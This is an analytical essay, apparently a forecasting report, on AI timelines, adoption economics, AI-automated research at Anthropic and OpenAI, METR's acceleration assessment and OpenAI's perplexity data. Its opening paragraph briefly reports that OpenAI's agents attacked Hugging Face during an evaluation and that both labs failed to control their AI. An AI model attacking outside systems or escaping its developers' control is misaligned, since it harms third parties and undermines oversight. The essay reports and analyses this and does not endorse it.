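The attack on Hugging Face is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an evaluation, before any release. They could answer that OpenAI was running the agents, which is a kind of deployment, and that better isolation would have stopped the attack. But they had also written that controlling AI whose goals may be faulty doesn't seem particularly hard. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most reason to control their AI, had both failed to do so.

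Members of the two groups later published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They called alignment unsolved and opposed letting AI control critical systems. They supported audits and public reporting, and wanted governments to be able to track companies' work, partly so that no company could set off an "intelligence explosion" in secret. These proposals would help governments impose a pause later, though none of them requires one.

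### How the two forecasts have fared

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Their later estimates of the pace were higher. At 65%, the superhuman coder forecast for March 2027 would arrive in about March 2028, 35 months after publication instead of 23. These are the forecasters' own grades, and an average across many predictions can hide large misses.

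AI revenue is ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, in which the fictional company OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current monthly revenue times 12) was just over $20 billion in 2025. It had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times, and reached nearly $70 billion by late September, according to *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026), which relied on unnamed sources. If those figures are right, OpenAI will take in roughly $40 billion in 2026 even if it stops growing. Its rival Anthropic had passed an annualised $65 billion by the end of July, Reuters reported, citing one source.

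Revenue supports this part of the forecast but doesn't confirm the reasoning behind it, because it is evidence that customers want AI rather than that AI is speeding up research. It is also evidence against very slow adoption, though people paid for electric light long before factories reorganised around electric motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor have responded to the events of 2026 mostly by asking for better evidence. When Google announced in May that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916, they and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, and had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. But they accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The essay list *At a glance* includes a June essay on why AI has not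 replaced software engineers, and won't, and an August essay on why agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

Kapoor and Narayanan have been less convincing about misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) took up their question of whether AI is normal. By their account, he accepted what they say about jobs but considered AI's dangers abnormal, because even developers don't know what a new model will be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore offers no protection against cyberattacks. Their case there depends instead on whether defenders improve as quickly as attackers.

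*AI as Normal Technology* made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI beat debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Giving to charity is not clearly against one's own interests, so the persuasion forecast hasn't clearly failed, but it looks weaker than in 2025.

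The larger claim is hard to test with news about AI models because it is a prediction about how AI spreads, not how capable it becomes. Evidence that could prove it wrong would have to come from the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a disappointing model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, nor a breakthrough less. In an interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's effects to take decades, "not months or years".

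### Firms, software and young workers

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will take almost ten years to reach 80%. If it follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, it will take about seven. Either would be faster than the spread of electricity but much slower than *AI 2027* forecasts. The survey counts a firm that has bought one chatbot subscription the same as one that has reorganised its whole business.

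Large firms are ahead in using AI agents. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were using them at scale, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms may be wasting money, or they may be paying now for changes that will raise profits later. Competition can also force them to pass the gains to customers. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, but a flat share is what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

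Programming should show the largest gains, because programmers adopted AI early and models are good at it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). People still have to decide what to build, test the software and find users.

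If coding became 2.8 times as fast but releases only 1.3 times as frequent, the simple formula for research speed implies that coding took roughly 36% of the time needed to release software. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56%. For instantaneous coding to produce the fourfold gain in *AI 2027*, coding would have to take 75% of the time. AI research may well involve more coding than ordinary software does, and 180% was the top of the range, so the comparison doesn't refute the forecast, but it is a reason to want measurements from inside the AI companies.

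AI's clearest effect on jobs so far is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. This fits AI 2027, which describes turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers in late 2026. It also fits the view of AI as a normal technology, since such technologies usually hurt some workers before others. Thompson had noted in May that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. Both findings can be true if firms keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners.

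### Nordhaus's tests and interest rates

If AI were about to transform the economy, some signs should appear in national statistics first. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for those signs. He used "singularity" to mean a point after which growth keeps accelerating because computers improve so quickly and can do so much of the work.

Whether that can happen depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace labour with computing when computing gets cheaper. If its price halves relative to wages, the ratio of spending on computing to spending on wages changes by a factor of

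2^(σ − 1)

If σ is 1.5, the ratio rises by 41%. As computing keeps getting cheaper, it makes up a growing share of the economy, and growth speeds up. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls by 29%. Computing becomes almost free, and growth depends on whatever remains scarce. Cheap food, similarly, did not make farming the centre of rich economies. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks is close to the claim that σ is below 1.

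Nordhaus therefore checked whether productivity growth was accelerating, whether the share of income going to owners of capital was rising, and whether computers and software made up a growing share of capital. Most of his tests came out negative. Both shares were rising, but so slowly that any singularity was many decades away.

By May 2026 the main signs were still missing. Kapoor and Narayanan, summarising Thompson, reported that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Investment in computing is the test that has changed most. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before. That spending reflects the companies' expectations of AI, which could be wrong.

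Investors' expectations should also affect interest rates. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow start from a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance that everybody dies, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have little reason to save, so interest rates have to rise to attract savings. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, no risk of extinction and expected growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everybody expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%.

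Nothing like that has happened. Inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds yielded less than 3% throughout 2025. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, found that long-term bond yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or to think an extreme outcome less likely.

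This is good evidence that most bond investors do not expect an economy like the one in AI 2040, but weaker evidence that they are right. The equation also treats everyone as one average person, but people who expect to lose their jobs to AI would save more, which pushes rates down. And a few investors who do expect such an economy can buy shares in AI companies without moving the bond market much. Those shares are expensive, but that only shows that investors expect large profits, as they also did from railways and electricity.

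### A precursor or a dead end?

Both forecasts leave room for language models to keep improving. A third group thinks the current method will never reach human-level intelligence, however much computing power developers use. Alliancy reported in September 2026 that Yann LeCun, who opposed the 2023 pause, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has left Meta and co-founded a company that takes a different approach, so he now has a commercial interest in the answer too.

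LeCun's best-known argument is about errors. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. If each has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of n words is still right is

(1 − e)^n

If each word has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a 5,000-word answer has less than a 1% chance. He wants systems that learn how the world works and predict the results of their actions, as children do long before they can read.

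The formula's weak point is its assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake. Models now check their work, run their code and correct mistakes. Their time horizons have grown from minutes to hours, which would have been very hard if the formula described them well. LeCun's comparison with human learning has held up better, since a teenager still learns to drive from far less experience than any model needs.

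Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols, because they fail unpredictably on unfamiliar problems. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión. Critics like him have been wrong about several particular tests, but their claim that AI is unreliable still fits much of the evidence from real work. Agents that write and run programs also use explicit rules, so some recent progress arguably supports Marcus's view. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI researchers may be unusually bad at finding new approaches.

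The case for delay depends partly on which failure the critics have in mind. If language models level off well below human ability, a pause would give researchers more time with systems that were never going to become uncontrollable. But even systems that aren't on the path to human-level intelligence can break into a company's computers. And if LeCun is right that a different method is needed, the people who find it may make fast progress using the chips and data centres that now run language models. Years of safety work on language models might then be of little use.

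### What forecasters mean by AGI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In July, forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, gave much earlier dates.

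| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a conversation test and does well on language puzzles, a school mathematics exam and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | "First general AI system": it passes a harder conversation test, answers expert questions, writes code and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
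| Superforecasters | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Some of the gap comes from the definitions. An AI could pass every Metaculus test and still be worse than a good lawyer or therapist, and one occupation that is hard to automate would delay the institute's date. But the institute does not require a robot that can build a model car. A superhuman coder could arrive in 2028 without meeting any of these definitions.

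The later dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. With an 80% chance of that happening and a median date of 2050 if it does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not only after 2050.

Definitions probably don't explain everything. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Metaculus forecasters choose their own questions, and people who expect AGI soon may be keener to answer questions about it. AI also does best on benchmarks, so experts could underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still be right about AI's progress in the work of lawyers and therapists.

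## How much of AI research AI now does

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how much of the research AI does from now on. If AI systems take over much of the work of building better AI, forecasts based on past progress will place AGI later than it arrives, and laws timed to match them will come too late. Suppose a dangerous ability is three years away at the old pace. If the pace doubles, it will arrive in 18 months, six months before a law that takes two years to pass and enforce.

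With each new model, developers would also have less time to verify that it is safe before it starts helping to build the next one. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez describes a loop in which a stronger model does more of the work on its successor, which therefore arrives sooner and does even more of the work on the model after that.

### Assistance, partial automation and the full loop

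People use the phrase "AI doing AI research" to describe different arrangements. In assistance, a researcher runs the project and gives the AI parts of it, such as writing a script. In partial automation, the AI carries out long stretches of the work, while people choose the questions and judge the answers. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human involvement.

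Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a case of partial automation. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

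Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have full recursive self-improvement. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. OpenAI wrote in September that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

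### How Anthropic counts Claude's work

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into the shared codebase it runs on. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the code not credited to Claude includes files generated by other programs.

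The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. People now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it.

Some of Anthropic's other tests come closer to research. The company asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the figures depend on how much the starting code can be improved, so they do not mean that real training runs 52 times as fast.

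Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed a model the work up to that point and asked it to propose the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. This selection favored the models, because the researcher could have done better each time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. These results suggest that the models are useful for second opinions but not reliable enough to direct research.

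In September, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", with people supervising. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) that the share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. Using models lets it rate far more work than people could read, but a model that credits Claude too readily would inflate every figure. If the same model had made all the ratings in the same way, the increase would be more reliable than the individual percentages.

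### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set this goal the previous autumn, and it made its own judgment that the system met the goal. It wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

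By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, including time agents spent on dead ends. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that these numbers measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

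Longer tasks are more informative. Over about six months, people had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents succeeded at only 35% of such tasks in October, according to the later figures above. If people still step in as often, agents finish fewer than 18% of these tasks without help.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew at every stage between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents don't explain all of the increase.

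### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

When AI makes coding instantaneous, as in the AI 2027 example above, the speed-up depends only on s, the share of research time that coding takes up. If AI removes just a fraction a of the coding work, research becomes

1 / (1 − s × a)

times as fast. Suppose coding takes 40% of research time and AI removes 80% of that. The remaining time is 60% plus 8%, or 68% of the original, so research runs about 1.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

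| Coding's share of research time | AI removes half of it | AI removes 80% | AI removes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 times as fast | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's index. If the 26% of work that Claude leads is a share of working time, and Claude needs no human time for any of it, research runs only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because people still supervise that work, or larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%.

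Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's time-horizon study, started from the eightfold rise in merged code instead. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that each doubling of code multiplies a researcher's output by the same factor. Output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This exceeds the simple formula's limit of two when coding takes half the time, because extra code can partly replace other work. For instance, a researcher can run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

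Kwa argues for allowing this. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, engineers could at most have doubled their code before the rest of the job held them back, but they produced eight times as much. So either much of the additional code is useful, or Anthropic's staff are writing a lot of code that hardly matters.

There is some evidence of the latter. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for this lowers the estimated gain per researcher to about 2. People also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to make by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. The economist Tom Cunningham calls these "Cadillac tasks". Kwa still thinks the gain per researcher is probably over 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable estimate, but says others at METR disagree.

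Faster researchers don't make the whole company faster by the same factor, because they still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, a 2.8-fold gain per researcher makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Correcting for wordy code lowers this to 1.4 to 1.5 times. Doubling the pace would take about a 3.5-fold gain per researcher.

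This explains how Anthropic could report eight times as much code and still deny a dramatic acceleration. When it introduced Mythos Preview in April, the company wrote that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". According to Benzinga (2026), the company said again in its August risk report that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, but with less confidence because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

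### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic had invited METR to examine that judgment. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied training data, computing use, scores for unreleased models and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

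The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. This estimate depends heavily on three models that finished training between July and October and that outsiders have never used. Without the newest data, Anthropic had estimated a factor of 1.7. Earlier in the year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* had found METR's time horizons close to their trend and identified Anthropic's index as the measure to watch.

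An acceleration in AI progress doesn't by itself show what caused it. Progress also sped up in 2024, when Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's merged code, and Epoch AI linked that speed-up to reasoning models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the more recent acceleration. Rodriguez explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration.

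That guess is very uncertain, but it helps reconcile the estimates. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic's research would have been 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. AI therefore makes the research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2). Kwa's method, applied to code from the spring, gives almost the same number. So METR could truthfully say that Anthropic's speed has doubled even though Anthropic could truthfully say that AI has not doubled it.

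Anthropic has promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its own development once AI has dramatically accelerated its progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI only has to be a plausible explanation for the doubling. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, which the company told investors in early November it "may imminently meet". Cotra works at METR, but she did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

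METR also criticized the August risk report. It agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. An Associated Press story carried by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, quotes METR's judgment that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

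Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a road map, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That argument is reasonable, but withholding the details also protects trade secrets, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its team disagreed on some points, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported.

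METR also warned that the index favours easily checked tasks, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look fast by comparison.

Staff polls suggest that AI has a large effect on research output, but they do not establish its exact size. In a March poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. The Indian Express reported that by October, users of the best internal model put the gain at about twelvefold on average. Under Greenblatt's rule, a twelvefold gain would make Anthropic's progress almost four times as fast, which is beyond the range METR gives. METR called these polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and a problematic framing. Programmers in METR's own 2025 trial had also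 misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

METR's figures therefore give some independent support to Amodei's claim that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build AI. They support the direction and the main cause, though "drastically" is a strong word for a factor between 1.3 and 3. In METR's figures, the change dates from October 2025, well before the summer. Amodei may have had the unreleased models in mind, since all three finished training after June. The assessment also covers only Anthropic, while he was describing the whole industry.

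### Where research agents fail

In an Anthropic research demonstration, AI agents had to find out how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. People supplied the scoring rule, which ran from the weak supervisor's own performance to what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but their method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

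*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and the authors may have favored their own approach. But they were also best placed to notice a weak argument, and METR's staff had a similar experience when models designed tests for them.

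In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam finds little sign of runaway acceleration at OpenAI and reads the company's results on real research tasks as flat. The time horizons fitted to OpenAI's figures above support that reading at an 80% success rate but not at 50%. An agent that often fails needs a person to watch it, and that person's time limits how many agents a laboratory can use well.

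### When the loop sustains itself

AI can make research faster without starting a runaway process. Every improvement in AI speeds up later research, but the easy improvements come first, so the next one usually takes more work. Call a the factor by which research speeds up each time AI doubles in capability, and b the factor by which the work needed for the next doubling grows. Each doubling then takes

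b / a

times as long as the one before. If b is smaller than a, the doublings come faster and faster with no outside help. If b is larger, the loop still helps, but progress slows unless people add more researchers or chips.

If each doubling gives a company twice as much AI labour from the same chips, and AI does all the research, Greenblatt's rule puts a at roughly 2^0.55, or 1.46. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling requires 1.2 times as much work as the last, the next two take 9.8 and 8.1 months. If each requires twice as much work, they take 16 and 22 months. AI could speed up a laboratory's research in either case, so we can't tell from METR's factor of two which case we are in.

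The work that people must still do can also limit the loop. If they must do 10% of the original work at the old speed, research can never be more than ten times as fast as before. Doubling AI's speed on the other 90% makes research 31% faster if AI was already ten times as fast as people, but only 4% faster if it was already a hundred times as fast. The loop therefore weakens unless AI also takes over the remaining tasks, which mostly require judgment, where the agents have done worst. Anthropic thinks research taste may be another ability that models lack for a time and then acquire. The rise from 51% to 64% in its next-step test is slight evidence for this.

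METR saw no major obstacle in methods, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version, so outsiders have no good way to estimate b.

Cotra calculates by simple extrapolation that if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data on automation and projects that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both calculations assume that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones were, which research on AI agents gives some reason to doubt.

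Progress can keep speeding up even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. By Kwa's account, computing power is tripling every year, which under Greenblatt's rule raises the effective research effort about 1.6-fold a year even without AI doing any of the work. Anthropic's threshold excludes this growth because it covers only acceleration due to AI. A government that wants more time to react has to consider both sources of acceleration, since a company can respect a limit on AI's role in research, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, and still advance faster each year by buying more chips.

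## OpenAI's perplexity curve

Outsiders can't follow Anthropic's progress in detail, but they can now see more of OpenAI's. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The essay reports the log-perplexity, or average error in predicting text or code, of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 in 2022. Pachocki considers this measure key to understanding how AI is advancing, and he wants developers to use it in setting shared limits. He concedes that publishing the figures helps OpenAI's competitors, though a steep improvement is also good publicity.

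### From probabilities to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position, it gives every possible token a probability of coming next. To score a model, developers take text that they kept out of its training, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

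N is the number of tokens, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the correct ones. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.15. The last token accounts for half of the total, because the formula heavily penalises a model for giving the correct token a low probability. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, here about 3.2. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens.

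Converting OpenAI's figures to perplexity depends on which logarithm it used. Pachocki equates log-perplexity with cross-entropy loss, which developers normally calculate with natural logarithms, as ZeroEntropy's *Perplexity* does in its definition. On that basis, GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.69, and 0.76 is a perplexity of 2.14. With base-2 logarithms, the same scores would be perplexities of 1.99 and 1.69.

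These small differences compound over a long text. A model that scores 0.76 gives a typical stretch of ten tokens about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 does. For 100 tokens, the ratio is about ten billion.

### Why prediction might indicate ability

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. Good predictions save storage space because a computer can assign short codes to likely tokens and longer codes to unlikely ones. With an ideal code, OpenAI's test data would take up 1.43 bits per token using GPT-3.5's predictions and 1.10 using those of a model at 0.76.

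To predict text well, a model has to learn what shaped the text. Simple patterns are enough to predict that a closing bracket will follow an opening one, but to predict the number a program prints, the model has to work out what the program does. Once it has learned the easy patterns, most further improvement has to come from harder ones. In experiments with smaller models, perplexity was a better predictor of a model's behaviour than its size or the computing power used to train it.

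Perplexity reflects better training methods as well as more chips. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, considers it a better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. Pachocki says perplexity should stay informative after other tests saturate.

The table shows what OpenAI associates with each score. The third column is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model with that score gives to the correct token.

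| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Over 45% | New abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | "Groundbreaking" results on open mathematical problems |
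| About 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities, of an unknown kind |

The result at 0.76 impressed Pachocki most. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model with that score, answers to questions its staff had long thought about began to appear one after another in a Slack thread. He thinks AI research could change just as suddenly.

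### Almost flat, then steep

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did a year later. The scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Large gaps separate GPT-5.2 from GPT-6.2, and GPT-6.2 from a newer internal model.

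*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data two days after OpenAI published them. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excluded the internal model.

The factor of seven is so large partly because OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stopped improving beforehand. GPT-4 came out about a year after the first GPT-3.5 models and scored 0.08 lower. On METR's slow line, a drop that size takes more than three and a half years. So before the slowdown, pretraining was improving at about half its 2026 pace.

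OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to the Free Press Journal. The company also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. METR gives AI more credit at Anthropic, estimating that it may account for about 80% of the acceleration there. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different companies and OpenAI's covers only pretraining.

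In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offered a more detailed version of the same explanation. gw wrote that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, which is about when the curve turns down. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then did several larger training runs in quick succession with computing power it had built up in the meantime.

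If gw is right, OpenAI went through a small, accidental version of the compute overhang that critics of the 2023 pause had warned about. gw isn't certain, but considers this the leading explanation and thinks METR's staff should have discussed it. I find it persuasive because it fits the timing and OpenAI's account. AI's contribution could still have been growing and made the same catch-up faster.

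Forecasts depend heavily on the explanation. Suppose OpenAI finished the 0.76 model in about September 2026. The table shows how long the next fall, to 0.70, would take at different rates.

| Assumed rate | Fall per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's line for 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 2 years 9 months |
| Average from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model | 0.051 | 14 months |
| METR's line since February 2026 | 0.156 | Under 5 months |

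If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the average rate over the whole period is the best guide of the three. But if AI has begun a lasting speedup in pretraining research, even the fastest rate could underestimate future progress.

### Could the shape be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test data is small.

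A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may have distorted the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer than GPT-4o, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it rises if a new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens and the model predicts the code equally well. With 5% fewer tokens, a score of 0.91 would become 0.96. The change could therefore have hidden a real improvement of 0.05 after GPT-4. But the switch came almost two years before the steep fall began, so it can't explain that fall.

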